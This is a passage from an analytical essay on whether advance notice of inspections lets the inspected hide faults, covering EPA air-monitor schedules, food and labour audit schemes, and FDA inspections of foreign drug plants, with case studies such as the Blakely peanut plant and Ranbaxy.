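The US government publishes the sampling dates for many air monitors. These monitors draw air through a filter for 24 hours, and a laboratory then weighs the particles on it. Because this is slow, many sites have taken a sample only one day in six, on a public national calendar. Under the Clean Air Act, an area whose readings are too high faces tighter controls, so local officials and industry have a reason to care more about pollution on sampling days than on other days.

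Eric Zou's "Unwatched Pollution" (2021) tested whether they did, using satellite data to compare air quality above the monitoring sites on days when the monitors were on and days when they were off. The satellite passes over on both kinds of day, and its instruments record how much the particles in the air block or scatter light.

Monitoring follows a six-day cycle, while traffic and factory work follow a seven-day week, so the monitored day shifts from Monday to Sunday to Saturday and so on through the week. Weather has no six-day cycle either. If pollution is consistently lower on monitored days, the most likely explanation is that people are responding to the monitoring schedule.

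Zou found that particle pollution was about 1.6 per cent lower on monitored days. The gap was largest in periods of high pollution, when an area was most at risk of breaking the federal standard. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days. They use these warnings to ask people to drive less and firms to cut emissions, so local governments may have helped to coordinate the reductions, though the satellite data cannot show which sources cut their emissions.

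The gap is small, probably because much of the pollution over a city comes from sources that nobody can switch off for a day, or whose operators have no reason to care about the monitor. The satellite measures particles through the whole depth of the air, not only at the ground where people breathe them, and it can't measure through cloud, so its 1.6 per cent figure only approximates the gap at street level.

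If the same gap held at ground level, average pollution over all six days would be about 1.3 per cent higher than the average over the monitored days. That error could matter in an area close to the limit, where the incentive to cut pollution on monitored days is strongest, but it is harmless far below the limit.

Regulators could remove the incentive without taking more samples by choosing sampling dates at random and keeping them secret. Continuous monitoring avoids the problem altogether because it leaves no days unmonitored.

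## Private audits of food and clothing factories

Mine inspectors have a legal right to enter a site, but a retailer that buys biscuits or shirts from another company has to write access into the contract. The buyer and supplier can therefore negotiate terms that the law sets for public inspectors, such as how much warning the factory gets, which site the auditor visits and who pays.

A buyer can send its own staff or hired auditors to check a supplier, or the supplier can get a certificate. The supplier usually picks and pays a commercial auditing firm, called a certification body or certifier, which checks the factory against a standard written by a separate scheme owner. Much of the food trade accepts certificates from any scheme recognised by the Global Food Safety Initiative (GFSI), an industry body. GFSI's *Position on the complementary role of 3rd party and 2nd party audits* (2021)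 gives the aim as "once certified, recognised everywhere", but buyers' own audits remain common.

Audits of labour conditions work in much the same way. Many clothing and food buyers use SMETA, an audit method owned by the membership organisation Sedex. Under Sedex's *SMETA 7.0 Annex 1 Glossary* (2025), a buyer can book a SMETA audit as announced, unannounced or semi-announced. A *semi-announced audit* takes place within a window that the buyer or audit firm specifies. Sedex's *Instruction on report writing* (2025) gives the example of a three-week window, from 2 to 23 September 2024.

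A factory that knows its audit will fall within a three-week window only has to comply until the auditor has visited, like the firm in the worked example that could narrow the date to 30 days.

### What the food schemes require

Food certification schemes were late to require unannounced audits. SQF, an American scheme, began requiring them for one audit in three in July 2014. Its owner said it was the first internationally accredited scheme to do so, in a statement reposted on IFSQN, a forum for food-safety staff. GFSI then made a similar rule a condition for recognising schemes in its 2020 requirements. Under GFSI's *Benchmark Requirements Implementation Handbook* (2024), a food-processing site must have at least one unannounced audit every three years. For farms, a scheme can either require one every four years or make 10 per cent of each year's audits unannounced. GFSI defines unannounced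 as "no notice".

The details for BRCGS, which began in Britain, come from its *Position Statement and Protocol on Unannounced Audits* (2024), and those for IFS, its German and French counterpart, come from IFS. The details for FSSC 22000 come from version 7, which FSSC (2026) published in May. Certifiers will apply that version from 1 April 2027, according to UKAS's *Technical Bulletin FSSC 22000 v7 Transition* (2026). For SQF, the 60-day window and the exclusions come from a copy of the current code on the checklist site SafetyCulture. SQF's next edition, which will not apply before 2 January 2027, keeps the three-year rule, according to SQFI's *Edition 10 FAQ*.

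| Scheme | Minimum of unannounced audits | When one can come | Dates the factory can rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRCGS | One every three years | The four months before the audit is due | Up to 10 justified days, plus days without production |
| IFS Food | At least every third audit | From 16 weeks before the due date to two weeks after | Up to 10 working days in at most three blocks, plus closures |
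| FSSC 22000 | One every three years, after the first certificate | On a date the certifier picks | Days agreed in advance with the certifier |
| SQF | One every three years | Within a 60-day window | Periods out of season or when the site is shut for business reasons |

Blackout dates give a factory little protection from unannounced audits, because they cover only ten of the roughly 87 weekdays in four months. BRCGS accepts a customer's visit for a first production run as a reason to block a date, but not a colleague's holiday, and it doesn't let a factory block one day every week. The certifier can also reject a date if it finds the reason unconvincing.

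The audit window gives the factory much more warning. A BRCGS site learns within three months of one audit whether the next will be unannounced, and in the other years its audits are announced. An unannounced audit can therefore happen in only about four months out of every 36, or about two under SQF. IFS tells factories to meet every requirement before the window opens. That is reasonable advice, but a factory that staged its compliance would start at the same time.

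Unannounced audits under FSSC 22000 are harder to predict, because the rules set no fixed window and the certifier decides which audit will be unannounced. But a three-year cycle normally contains two of the lighter *surveillance audits*, one of which must be unannounced, so if the first was announced, the factory can expect the second not to be. FSSC also lets the certifier tell the factory the window for the audit, typically 30 days, when an auditor needs a visa.

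The schemes have paid more attention to delays at the gate. BRCGS auditors must start inspecting production within 30 minutes of arriving, and IFS auditors typically start after about 30 minutes. FSSC allows an hour, but the auditor chooses the order in which to inspect the buildings. These limits make sense because the warned kitchens in Las Vegas fixed a lot in under an hour and a half.

A factory that turns the auditor away faces a harsher penalty than it would for most bad audits. Under IFS, the certifier withdraws the certificate within two working days, and the scheme emails customers who follow the site. BRCGS suspends the certificate until a new unannounced audit, which takes place within four months. It also stops sites from switching certifiers in the four months before an audit is due. BRCGS's *Position Statements for Issue 9* (2026) keeps this rule.

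Retailers in the IFS network treat an announced audit plus a separate on-site check of essential requirements as equivalent to an unannounced audit, according to IFS (2024). The factory still has to meet the one-in-three rule.

Labour audits leave the choice of notice more to the parties. Sedex lets its members request announced, semi-announced or unannounced audits. When it consulted on a proposal to tighten the rules, 48 per cent of those who replied by email called the change unworkable, though some agreed with it in theory. Suppliers feared disruption, and others worried that the paperwork would not be ready. Sedex's *Updates to SMETA Guidance External Consultation Summary Report* records the compromise, which was to recommend semi-announced audits as the default and announced ones only for logistical or other valid reasons. The recommendation sets no minimum number of unannounced audits,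 so a factory whose customers never request one may never have one. The rival scheme amfori BSCI, which many European retailers use, has long offered the same three kinds of audit.

### Coached workers and second sets of books

Much of the best-known evidence on staged compliance in private audits comes from China in the 2000s. Roberts and Engardio (2006), in the BusinessWeek article *Secrets, Lies, and Sweatshops*, described a pen factory in Ningbo that supplied Walmart. An administrator there, Tang Yinghong, said that Walmart had caught the factory breaking its rules on pay and overtime three times, and that a fourth failure would end the contract. A consultant then offered to get the factory through its next audit for $5,000.

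According to Tang, the consultant explained how to make false records that looked authentic and told managers which questions to expect. He also suggested getting workers with grievances out of the building on the day of the audit. The factory passed without changing its practices. This is one man's account, but the existence of such a service suggests that the consultant had other customers.

Only one of these tricks, sending the angriest workers away for the day, requires a manager to know the audit date or at least hear from the gate in time. False payroll records work just as well in a surprise audit, provided that the factory keeps them up to date. Surprise should therefore help most with what auditors see in the factory and least with what they read in its records. Auditors check hours and wages mostly through records, and these are what factories have the strongest reason to lie about.

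Egels-Zandén (2007), in *Suppliers' Compliance with MNCs' Codes of Conduct*, avoided relying on paperwork by interviewing workers without telling their employers. He studied nine Chinese suppliers of Swedish toy retailers. All nine broke the retailers' codes, and most broke most of the standards he examined. They had deceived the retailers' monitors by keeping the part of the business the monitors saw separate from the part that ran production. Nine factories in one industry can't show how common this was, and workers may exaggerate. But the interviews provide evidence about conditions that did not come from the auditors, which few studies of private auditing have.

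### The showcase factory

A supplier can also deceive the auditor without hiding anything in the audited building. *The China Price* (Harney, 2008), a journalist's book, describes manufacturers that ran a "five-star" factory for the auditors and made some of the same orders in a "shadow" factory that the buyer didn't know about. The five-star factory kept legal hours and had proper fire exits, while the shadow factory had longer hours and worse conditions.

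In this arrangement, the inspected party selects the sample. The buyer wants to know how its shirts are made, but it approves a particular factory, and the supplier decides how much of the work to do there. The auditor sees only that part. The showcase factory's records may be accurate, so nobody there has to lie about working hours.

Making audits less predictable does not help when a supplier shows auditors one site and also uses another, because auditors still go to the address the supplier gave. Even daily audits of the showcase site would find excellent conditions. Such audits could also make matters worse, because a supplier that can no longer hide overtime at the approved site may move it to the other one.

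The food schemes have rules for companies with several sites, but these cover only the sites that the company declares. FSSC requires certifiers to audit secondary sites and off-site storage during an unannounced audit. When it lets a certifier sample from more than 20 sites, the certifier must still visit all of them within the three-year cycle.

A buyer can check whether a supplier's records account for its output without visiting the factory. Suppose the buyer orders 100,000 shirts a month from one supplier, and each shirt takes 20 minutes to sew. That is about 33,300 hours of sewing a month, or the work of 160 people on a 48-hour week. If the approved factory has 90 sewing workers and its records show nobody working more than 48 hours a week, those workers can account for only about 18,700 hours. The other 14,600 hours were worked either in a second factory or as overtime missing from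 the records.

The buyer can't tell from this calculation which explanation is correct, and a supplier can make the result less clear by claiming that its workers sew faster. The calculation also fails if the factory has other customers whose orders the buyer can't see. But it uses information the buyer already has, and it doesn't depend on when the auditor comes.

### A "superior" peanut plant

In the autumn and winter of 2008 to 2009, Salmonella in peanut products made 714 people ill in 46 US states and may have contributed to nine deaths, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Investigators traced the outbreak to a Peanut Corporation of America plant in Blakely, Georgia. Other companies used the plant's peanut butter and paste in products such as crackers and ice cream.

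The plant had passed a private audit less than a year earlier. *Food Problems Elude Private Inspectors* (Moss and Martin, 2009), a New York Times article, describes the audit. Kellogg, a customer, relied on an auditor from the American Institute of Baking, but the peanut company paid for the visit and knew that he was coming. He had less than a day to inspect a plant that processed several million pounds of peanuts a month. He was an expert in fresh produce and did not know that peanuts were prone to Salmonella, and the audit did not require him to test for it. In his report of 27 March 2008, he rated the plant's food safety "superior".

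Nestlé had twice reached the opposite conclusion about the company. Its own auditors visited Blakely in 2002 and objected to poor controls against Salmonella and too little separation between raw and roasted peanuts. In 2006 they went to the company's plant in Plainview, Texas, and found dozens of dead mice. Nestlé bought from neither plant. These reports became public in March 2009, when a committee of the US House of Representatives held a hearing on the outbreak.

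Inspectors from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already suspected the Blakely plant when they inspected it in January 2009. They found mould, gaps that could let in rain, and Salmonella on the floor. They also demanded the company's laboratory records, which showed that its own tests had detected Salmonella about a dozen times in 2007 and 2008, and that it had shipped products from those batches, in some cases after a second test came back negative. State inspectors had visited repeatedly in the preceding years and recorded dirt and other sanitation problems, but they did not know about the test results, which the company had no duty to report.

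A surprise audit in March 2008 would probably have found a dirtier plant, but advance notice looks like a minor reason for the wrong grade. Nestlé's auditors presumably came by appointment too, since a possible customer can't walk in unannounced, and they saw enough to reject the plant as a supplier. The most damning evidence was in a file, and it stayed there whether or not the plant had been warned. Nestlé sent its own staff to protect its brand, while the 2008 auditor worked for a firm paid by the peanut company.

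This is only a rough comparison, because the two visits at Blakely were six years apart and the dead mice were in another state. A larger study, *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016), supports the point about payment. In nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers' working conditions, auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid than when the buyer did.

An auditor who had asked for the laboratory file might have received a falsified one. In 2015 a federal court sentenced the company's owner, Stewart Parnell, to 28 years in prison for offences that included sending customers false laboratory certificates.

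### Comparing audits within one scheme

Comparing what auditors find at announced and unannounced audits in the same scheme would be a better test than looking at a single plant. The schemes could do this because GFSI requires reports and certificates to show which audits were unannounced. Outsiders mostly can't see the reports, since the audited company owns them and decides who sees them. Published comparisons seem to be scarce, and simply comparing the average results of the two kinds of audit would be misleading anyway.

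Announced and unannounced audits cover different mixes of factories, which biases comparisons between them. Factories can volunteer for unannounced audits every year, and confident ones have a reason to, because BRCGS adds a plus sign to their grade and IFS gives them a star. First audits are normally announced, and new sites probably have more faults than experienced ones. BRCGS also audits sites with poor grades every six months but still requires only one unannounced audit every three years. A weak site that stayed on that timetable would have five announced audits for each unannounced one, compared with two for a good site.

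Suppose announced audits find four faults at each of 90 good sites and 20 at each of 10 weak ones, and unannounced audits always find 20 per cent more.

| Over three years | Announced audits | Faults per audit | Unannounced audits | Faults per audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 good sites | 180 | 4.0 | 90 | 4.8 |
| 10 weak sites | 50 | 20.0 | 10 | 24.0 |
| All sites | 230 | 7.5 | 100 | 6.7 |

Surprise audits would average about 10 per cent fewer faults across the scheme, although they found 20 per cent more at every site. All three biases make surprise audits appear to find fewer faults, so finding no difference between the two kinds of audit would not show that notice is harmless.

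Under the one-in-three rule, each site eventually has both announced and unannounced audits, so a scheme could compare each site with itself, as Makofske did with the Las Vegas kitchens. The comparison could still be biased, because sites may influence which year the unannounced audit falls in. The certifier decides, but BRCGS has it discuss the options with the site first, and a factory having a bad year could press for an announced audit. If certifiers drew the year at random, the schemes would have something close to a randomised trial at almost no cost.

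### When more audits lead to more hiding

A buyer that suspects its suppliers of faking compliance may audit them more. Plambeck and Taylor (2016), in *Supplier Evasion of a Buyer's Audit*, modelled a supplier that can spend money on complying, on deceiving the auditor, or on both. They found that under some conditions more auditing leads the supplier to hide more and comply less. Publicising bad audit reports and lending money to suppliers can have the same effect.

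A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this happens. The supplier chooses a level of compliance, e, which is the probability that the factory has no violation. It also chooses a level of hiding, h, which is the probability that an auditor misses a violation that is there. An audit takes place with probability a, and a supplier that is caught loses a contract worth 50. Perfect compliance costs 50 and perfect concealment costs 25, with the first steps towards each much cheaper than the last. The supplier picks e and h to make its total expected cost as small as possible:

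50a(1 − e)(1 − h) + 50e² + 25h².

The first term is the expected loss of the contract, where each kind of spending makes the other less useful. A factory that hides violations well gains little by complying, because the auditor would have missed them anyway, and a factory that complies has little to hide.

| Chance of an audit | Compliance (e) | Hiding (h) | Chance that the buyer catches a violation |
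|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8% | 18% | 15% |
| 40% | 13% | 35% | 23% |
| 60% | 15% | 51% | 25% |
| 80% | 12% | 71% | 21% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

More auditing increases compliance until the audit rate reaches about 60 per cent, though hiding grows faster, and after that compliance falls. As the buyer approaches auditing every supplier, it sees fewer and fewer failures and could easily conclude that its programme had worked, although by then no supplier complies. Paying suppliers more has the same effect here, because it makes the contract more valuable and so gives them more reason to hide violations.

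The result depends on concealment costing little. If perfect concealment cost 75 instead of 25, compliance would rise with every increase in auditing, from 9 per cent when a fifth of suppliers are audited to 40 per cent when all are. Where concealment costs little, a buyer would do better to make it more expensive than to send more auditors.

Unannounced audits are one way to make violations harder to hide, since a factory must keep its workers coached all year instead of for a week. But a forged payroll needs updating every month either way, and a shadow factory costs the same to run whether or not the audit of the main site is announced. Interviewing workers away from the factory and adding up sewing hours should do more than a secret date to make those two deceptions harder.

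## US inspections of foreign drug plants

The FDA inspects the factories that make medicines for American patients. For decades, it has almost always inspected plants in the United States unannounced but has generally given plants abroad advance notice, sometimes 12 weeks, though they make the same drugs under the same rules. In *Drug Safety*, Denigan-Macauley (2020) described both practices to a Senate committee on behalf of GAO, which questioned whether the two kinds of inspection were equivalent.

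The practice of giving foreign plants notice of inspections covered most of the industry. By September 2023, 58 per cent of the establishments registered to make drugs for the US market were overseas, with the largest numbers in India and China, according to GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024).

### Why foreign plants got weeks of notice

No rule required the FDA to announce its foreign inspections. Officials told GAO that they announced them to avoid wasted trips, get the plant's help with travel, and keep investigators safe. In slides on the FDA's practice, Sweeney (2025) also mentions visas, translators and the high cost of each trip.

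The length of notice depended on where the investigators were based. According to Denigan-Macauley, those who flew in from the United States generally gave about 12 weeks. Those in the FDA's China office gave five business days for routine visits and none when investigating a specific concern. The India office usually gave three to five days but could give as little as 30 minutes. In fiscal year 2018, though, local staff took part in only 27 per cent of the inspections in China and 10 per cent of those in India, so most plants inspected in both countries got the long notice.

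Foreign and domestic inspections differed in more than notice. Investigators from the United States visited several plants back to back on a three-week trip, sometimes in three countries, so extra days at a suspicious plant meant fewer days at the next one. The inspected plant also usually supplied the translator, who could be one of its employees. Any of these differences could cause a gap between foreign and domestic results.

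GAO interviewed 18 investigators who worked abroad. Fourteen saw drawbacks in giving notice, mainly that plants could use the time to clean up and write new operating procedures, and 12 generally preferred unannounced inspections. Three thought notice could help, for instance before the FDA approves a new drug, when the plant has to assemble documents and staff. Some said announced inspections still uncovered serious faults, because electronic records are time-stamped when someone creates, changes or deletes them.

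One of GAO's examples fits that last point. A plant in Turkey that made penicillin and other drugs had repeatedly detected penicillin outside the penicillin area. Traces of penicillin in another medicine can kill an allergic patient. The plant probably had weeks of warning, because investigators from the United States took part in every inspection outside India and China in 2018, but its own test results still revealed the contamination.

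One investigator told GAO that the FDA had no data to compare announced and unannounced inspections. Until June 2020, the FDA's database had no field for recording whether an inspection was announced.

### Secret travel to India

The FDA first tried dropping advance notice of inspections in India in January 2014. The journalist Katherine Eban describes this in an extract from her book *Bottle of Lies*, for which she obtained about 20,000 internal FDA documents. Altaf Lal had become head of the FDA's India office in 2013, soon after Ranbaxy, India's largest drug company, pleaded guilty to seven felonies related to falsified data. He found that the companies under inspection were arranging the investigators' travel, golf outings and trips to the Taj Mahal. Hotel staff passed on the investigators' itineraries, and executives at different companies traded information in a WhatsApp group.

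Lal persuaded headquarters to make all inspections in India short-notice or unannounced, and to stop letting companies arrange investigators' travel. His colleague Atul Agrawal took over communications with the visiting investigators and booked their travel through the US embassy, because staff in the FDA's India office had been leaking plans to the industry.

The first visit was scheduled for a Monday, at a Ranbaxy plant responsible for glass fragments in millions of tablets of a generic cholesterol drug. Agrawal feared the date had already leaked, so he booked flights outside the FDA's travel system and moved the inspection to the Sunday. Two investigators went straight to the quality control laboratory. They found dozens of workers backdating forms on staff training, laboratory analysis and cleaning, and a notebook listing the documents still to be forged. Flies swarmed in the room where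 staff prepared samples. The FDA sent a warning letter and barred the plant's drugs from the United States.

The workers were preparing for investigators they expected the next day, so the secret bookings had not kept the inspection secret. The investigators saw the forgery because they came a day early. The researchers who ran the Danish hospital trial planned a similar deception when they let hospitals assume that a survey would be three months later than its real date.

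The Ranbaxy case also shows that advance notice can make a plant's records unreliable. Workers were filling in past records over a weekend, and by Monday an investigator might have found nothing wrong with them. Records that a plant should complete day by day are good evidence only if it has had no time to fill them in later. At the peanut plant, by contrast, the damaging test results stayed in the file whether or not anyone had warned the company.

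Elsewhere, the investigators found birds in a sterile manufacturing site, and a laboratory that had perfect paperwork for sterility tests on samples that didn't exist. The FDA grades each inspection. *No Action Indicated* means any deficiencies were insignificant, *Voluntary Action Indicated* (VAI) means the FDA leaves the plant to correct them, and *Official Action Indicated* (OAI) means they are serious enough for the FDA to act. According to Eban, the rate of OAI grades rose by almost 60 per cent under the programme.

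She does not give the number of inspections or the rate before the programme. If the earlier rate was close to the 8 per cent that GAO found for foreign inspections between fiscal years 2012 and 2018, it would have risen to just under 13 per cent, or about five additional serious grades per 100 inspections. The figure has an advantage over most comparisons of its kind because the new rule covered every inspection in India, so the FDA was not reserving unannounced inspections for plants it suspected.

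But this compares two periods, and other things could have changed between them. Investigators had just learned from the Ranbaxy case to look for falsified data, and they might have found more of it even in announced inspections. The FDA may also have chosen different plants to inspect, which can change the OAI rate a great deal. According to GAO, 30 per cent of the FDA's drug inspections ended in an OAI grade in fiscal year 2021, up from 13 per cent in 2019. The rate rose even though the FDA was announcing every inspection in 2021, at home and abroad, because of the pandemic (GAO, *Drug Safety*, 2022). This was probably because the FDA had postponed most routine visits and was mainly inspecting plants it already had cause to worry about.

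### Conflicting reasons for ending the programme

The FDA ended the programme in the summer of 2015 and went back to announcing routine inspections. Eban reports that it gave no explanation. Years later a spokesperson said only that the agency had decided to stop "after evaluation of the pilot". She points out that the public was angry about drug prices and that the FDA was under political pressure to approve more cheap medicines, and a programme that shut out Indian factories made that harder. This is a plausible motive, but she quotes nobody who says it was the reason.

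The FDA gave GAO a fuller explanation, saying it had not extended the initiative because it lacked a sufficient protocol and evaluation criteria and still needed to analyse the data collected so far. That is hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's statement, since the FDA can't have evaluated much without criteria or a finished analysis. The lack of a protocol is a fair criticism, though, and it applies equally to anyone who cites the 60 per cent as proof. In a memo for the hearing *Protecting American Health Security*, staff of the House Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations (2024) described the pilot as a success at exposing misconduct but did not mention the missing protocol.

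GAO describes the programme as cutting notice to one business day or less, so some of its inspections may not have been complete surprises. FDA officials said they had kept parts of the programme. The agency had stopped involving plants in investigators' travel, and colleagues now briefed investigators before inspections. But in GAO's 2020 testimony, FDA officials still listed plants' help with travel among their reasons for announcing inspections. In 2025, the FDA promised clearer rules for refusing hotels and transport from the companies it inspects.

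### The pilot that began in 2022

Congress told the FDA to try again and set aside $3.5 million of its 2021 budget for pilots of unannounced and short-notice inspections abroad. This time the agency planned a controlled study based on a statistical model, according to Citeline's *US FDA Takes A Scientific Look At Hot-Button Issue Of Unannounced Foreign Inspections*. The pilot started in India in March 2022, but in China it was still on hold that April because of Covid-19 restrictions, according to *Unannounced FDA inspections have started in India, not China*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for people who work on drug regulation.

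According to GAO, plants in the unannounced group get 72 hours' notice or less, sometimes less than an hour, while plants in the announced group get at least eight weeks. The FDA aims for about 250 inspections in each group across the two countries. It collects data on time and cost, surveys the investigators, and records what they observe at each plant.

A 72-hour cut-off leaves plants time to prepare. One investigator quoted by Eban said, "You give them a weekend, they'll put up a building," and 72 hours can include a weekend. In Las Vegas, an average warning of 84 minutes cut critical violations by nearly a quarter. If many plants in the unannounced group get two or three days' notice, the pilot will understate what surprise inspections would reveal.

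By May 2024 the FDA had begun 114 pilot inspections in India, 94 of them unannounced, and 28 in China, 16 of them unannounced. The other 32 were announced. At an OAI rate of 8 per cent, two or three of those would receive the most serious grade, far too few to compare with the unannounced inspections.

Even the full pilot may be too small if the OAI grade is the measure. If surprise raises the OAI rate by 60 per cent, from 8 to 12.8 per cent, 250 inspections in each group would give only about a 40 per cent chance of a statistically significant result. The FDA would need about 630 in each group for an 80 per cent chance. The planned number would be enough to reliably detect a doubling of the rate. The FDA could learn more from the same inspections by counting individual deficiencies, because inspectors find at least one in most inspections.

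The number of investigators could also bias the comparison. The FDA decided, for safety, to send two investigators to each unannounced inspection, while in the past most foreign inspections had only one. If announced inspections in the pilot still have one, any extra findings from unannounced inspections could be due to the second investigator. GAO also doesn't say whether the FDA picks at random which plants get notice.

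### What surprise costs the FDA

Sending two investigators on a surprise inspection takes twice the staff time of an ordinary one, unless the pair finishes sooner than one person would, and the FDA is short of staff. It had 51 vacancies among its drug investigators in June 2024, up from 25 in November 2021, and seven of the nine posts in its China office were empty. It made 1,065 drug inspections in fiscal year 2023, 36 per cent fewer than in 2019.

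The FDA rarely inspects drug plants in India and China. In fiscal year 2023 it made 212 drug inspections in India, where it had 592 plants to cover, or about one inspection per plant every two years and nine months. In China it made 90 inspections and had 487 plants to cover, or one per plant every five years or more. If inspections came at random, a plant's chance of one on any given day would be about 1 in 1,000 in India and 1 in 2,000 in China.

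If an Indian plant weighs only money, surprise inspections would deter it from cutting a corner only if getting caught cost it about 1,000 times what it saved each day. An FDA penalty could be that large. A plant on an *import alert*, a list that lets US authorities detain its products at the border, can lose its American customers, which is probably a much bigger loss than the fines that Massey Energy contested. The FDA also inspects riskier plants first, so a plant with a poor record should face a daily chance of inspection higher than 1 in 1,000. But halving the number of inspections would double the penalty needed, and a plant that sells mostly to other countries has less to lose.

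The practical problems in the pilot's first phase were smaller than the FDA's reasons for announcing inspections might suggest. The phase took place in India, and the FDA evaluated it in April 2023. GAO lists four awkward visits. On two of them, investigators found another country's regulator already on site, which caused no difficulty. A third plant had gone out of business, and staff at the fourth, which was on an import alert, said they were not ready for an inspection. Both times, the FDA sent the investigators to a different plant the next day. GAO doesn't say how many inspections the phase included, so the rate of wasted trips is unknown.

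The obstacles in China have been harder to overcome. Travel restrictions, a new visa process and new laws on espionage and national security slowed inspections. An unannounced inspection there depends on whether investigators can enter the country and feel safe collecting a factory's records.

The FDA does not seem to have published any comparison of what the two kinds of inspection found. GAO received the pilot's evaluation plan and first-phase report, and accepted that they met its recommendation on study design. The details GAO made public from that report concern logistics. In 2024, officials expected the final evaluation to take several more years.

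### Expansion before the results

On 6 May 2025, without waiting for that evaluation, the FDA announced that it would expand unannounced inspections abroad, following an executive order from President Trump (Eglovitch and Mezher, 2025, *FDA to expand unannounced foreign inspections after Trump executive order*). The change covers food and other medical products as well as drugs. In the FDA's press release, the commissioner, Martin Makary, said that foreign companies had benefited from a double standard and that it would end that day.

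The release argued that the FDA found serious deficiencies more than twice as often abroad as at home, even though foreign firms had advance notice. *FDA Foreign Inspection Gap Grows as U.S. Drug Imports Surge*, an EIN Presswire press release about a study by the head of a regulatory data company and a co-author, suggests that unannounced inspections would probably reveal even more problems abroad. The study found objectionable conditions in 61.9 per cent of foreign inspections and 49.3 per cent of American ones between 2014 and 2024. For drug plants alone, GAO found a smaller gap from 2012 to 2018, with deficiencies of some kind in 64 per cent of foreign inspections and 59 per cent of domestic ones.

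These figures are not evidence that notice hides faults. Foreign plants may be worse, or the FDA may be more selective about which ones are worth a long trip. If notice does hide faults, the true gap is wider than the recorded one, but the recorded gap could also arise if notice made no difference.

In *Investing in FDA's Inspectional Enterprise*, Miller and Zeta give the FDA's latest figures on how often inspectors from its two foreign offices arrive unannounced. The numbers of announced and unannounced inspections in the table are calculated from their percentages.

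| FDA office and fiscal year | All inspections | Share unannounced | Unannounced | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, 2025 | 139 | 47% | about 65 | about 74 |
| India, 2026 to date | 76 | 87% | about 66 | about 10 |
| China, 2025 | 192 | 19% | about 36 | about 156 |
| China, 2026 to date | 114 | 61% | about 70 | about 44 |

According to Lachman Consultants' *Inspectional enterprise the FDA is building for tomorrow* (2026), the FDA's fiscal year runs from October to September and the article came out in August 2026, so the 2026 figures cover an unfinished year. News India Times' *US Regulator Steps Up Surprise Inspections At Indian Drugmakers* wrongly assigned the 87 per cent to a fiscal year that ended on 31 March.

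In India the share of unannounced inspections nearly doubled because the number of announced inspections fell from about 74 to about 10, while the number of unannounced inspections hardly changed. Part of the drop reflects the shorter period, but if the 2026 count ran to the end of June or later, the India office was inspecting at least a quarter less often than the year before. In China, both the share and the number of unannounced inspections nearly doubled.

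The figures also leave out many inspections. The FDA's India office made 139 inspections in fiscal year 2025, but the FDA graded 212 inspections of Indian drug plants in calendar year 2025. Teams from the United States probably made most of the others, and Miller and Zeta don't say how many of those teams' inspections were unannounced.

The expansion will make the pilot harder to finish. The pilot needs about 250 announced inspections for comparison, and had 32 by May 2024. If nearly every inspection in India is now unannounced, the few announced ones are probably special cases, such as visits before a drug's approval, and would make a poor control group.

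Some of the new unpredictability is unintended. RAPS reported that the FDA has been unable to make its routine visits every two years because it has been concentrating on riskier plants. "There is less predictability about when we will come," Sweeney said. Managers who can't count on a two-year cycle have less idea when to prepare, but their plant may go longer without a visit.

### Fewer serious grades in India

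Serious grades became rarer in India as the share of unannounced inspections rose, though they should have become more common if surprise exposes more violations. Rediff, an Indian news site, gives the grades for drug plants in two calendar years.

| Grade | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No Action Indicated | 158 (56%) | 109 (51%) |
| Voluntary Action Indicated | 106 (37%) | 92 (43%) |
| Official Action Indicated | 20 (7.0%) | 11 (5.2%) |
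| All graded inspections | 284 | 212 |

The fall from 20 OAI grades to 11 overstates the change, because there were a quarter fewer inspections. The share of inspections graded OAI fell by 1.8 percentage points, but with so few cases the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 6 points to a rise of about 2. Meanwhile, the share of inspections that found any significant deficiency rose from 44 to 49 per cent, which could also be due to chance.

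A real effect of surprise could easily be undetectable in these numbers. If surprise raised the OAI rate by 60 per cent, and the unannounced share went from 10 per cent in 2024 to 50 per cent in 2025, the FDA would have given about 18 OAI grades in 2025 instead of 15. Chance alone can move a count of that size by four or more in either direction.

Some serious grades for 2025 may also be missing. The FDA usually takes 45 to 90 days to grade an inspection, but Sun Pharmaceutical learned only in December that its Halol plant had received an OAI grade for an inspection in June. An analyst quoted by Rediff offered another explanation for the fall, that the FDA had already dealt with the weakest plants and was now looking at more complex products. Deterrence could also explain it, if Indian plants that expected surprise visits had started to comply all year. The figures do not separate announced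 from unannounced inspections, so it is unclear from them whether the 11 plants had been warned.

The FDA could settle much of this by publishing grades separately for announced and unannounced inspections, along with the reason for each visit and the number of investigators. Since 2020, it has recorded whether each inspection was announced.

### Papers in the lockers at Chengdu

In August 2026 FDA inspectors visited Chengdu Shengnuo Biopharm, a Chinese plant that makes the active ingredients for copies of weight-loss drugs. They caught quality control staff running from the laboratory with documents and stuffing them into lockers across the hall, according to *Black mould, bugs found at Chinese plants making GLP-1 compounding agents*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times based on the inspection records. The inspectors could not recover all the documents. Other staff poured product samples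 into sinks. The inspectors also found black mould on equipment. The parent company disclosed eight official observations, and the FDA listed the plant on an import alert on 19 September, according to NDTV.

Neither report says whether the inspection was unannounced, so the case may not show what surprise reveals. If the China office's staff carried out the inspection, the office's figure of 61 per cent makes it more likely than not that it was unannounced. The plant staff's behaviour also suggests that it was, because a plant with eight weeks' warning would normally have moved its papers before the inspectors came. But staff at an announced inspection may also panic when an inspector heads for a room they had not expected to show.

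If the visit to Chengdu was a surprise, keeping the date secret was not enough to protect the evidence. Staff destroyed samples while inspectors were in the building, much as the crews at Upper Big Branch used the time before an inspector reached them. More inspectors, going straight to the laboratory as they did at Ranbaxy, would have had a better chance of saving the documents. This is a reason to send two inspectors, in addition to their safety.

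The same news report describes a second plant, Nanjing Chengong Pharmaceutical. In September, inspectors found that workers there had been buying ingredients from other factories and putting their own company's seal of approval on them without reviewing the test data. The FDA had last inspected this plant in March 2025, 18 months earlier, and the Chengdu plant in September 2023, almost three years earlier.

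### Harm to patients

An inspection grade records what an investigator saw, so it can't show whether advance notice affects the people who take the drugs. Reports of serious adverse events, such as hospital stays and deaths, measure harm to patients more directly. Suppose researchers compared these reports for generics with the same active ingredient made in India and in the United States, and found more reports for the Indian-made ones.

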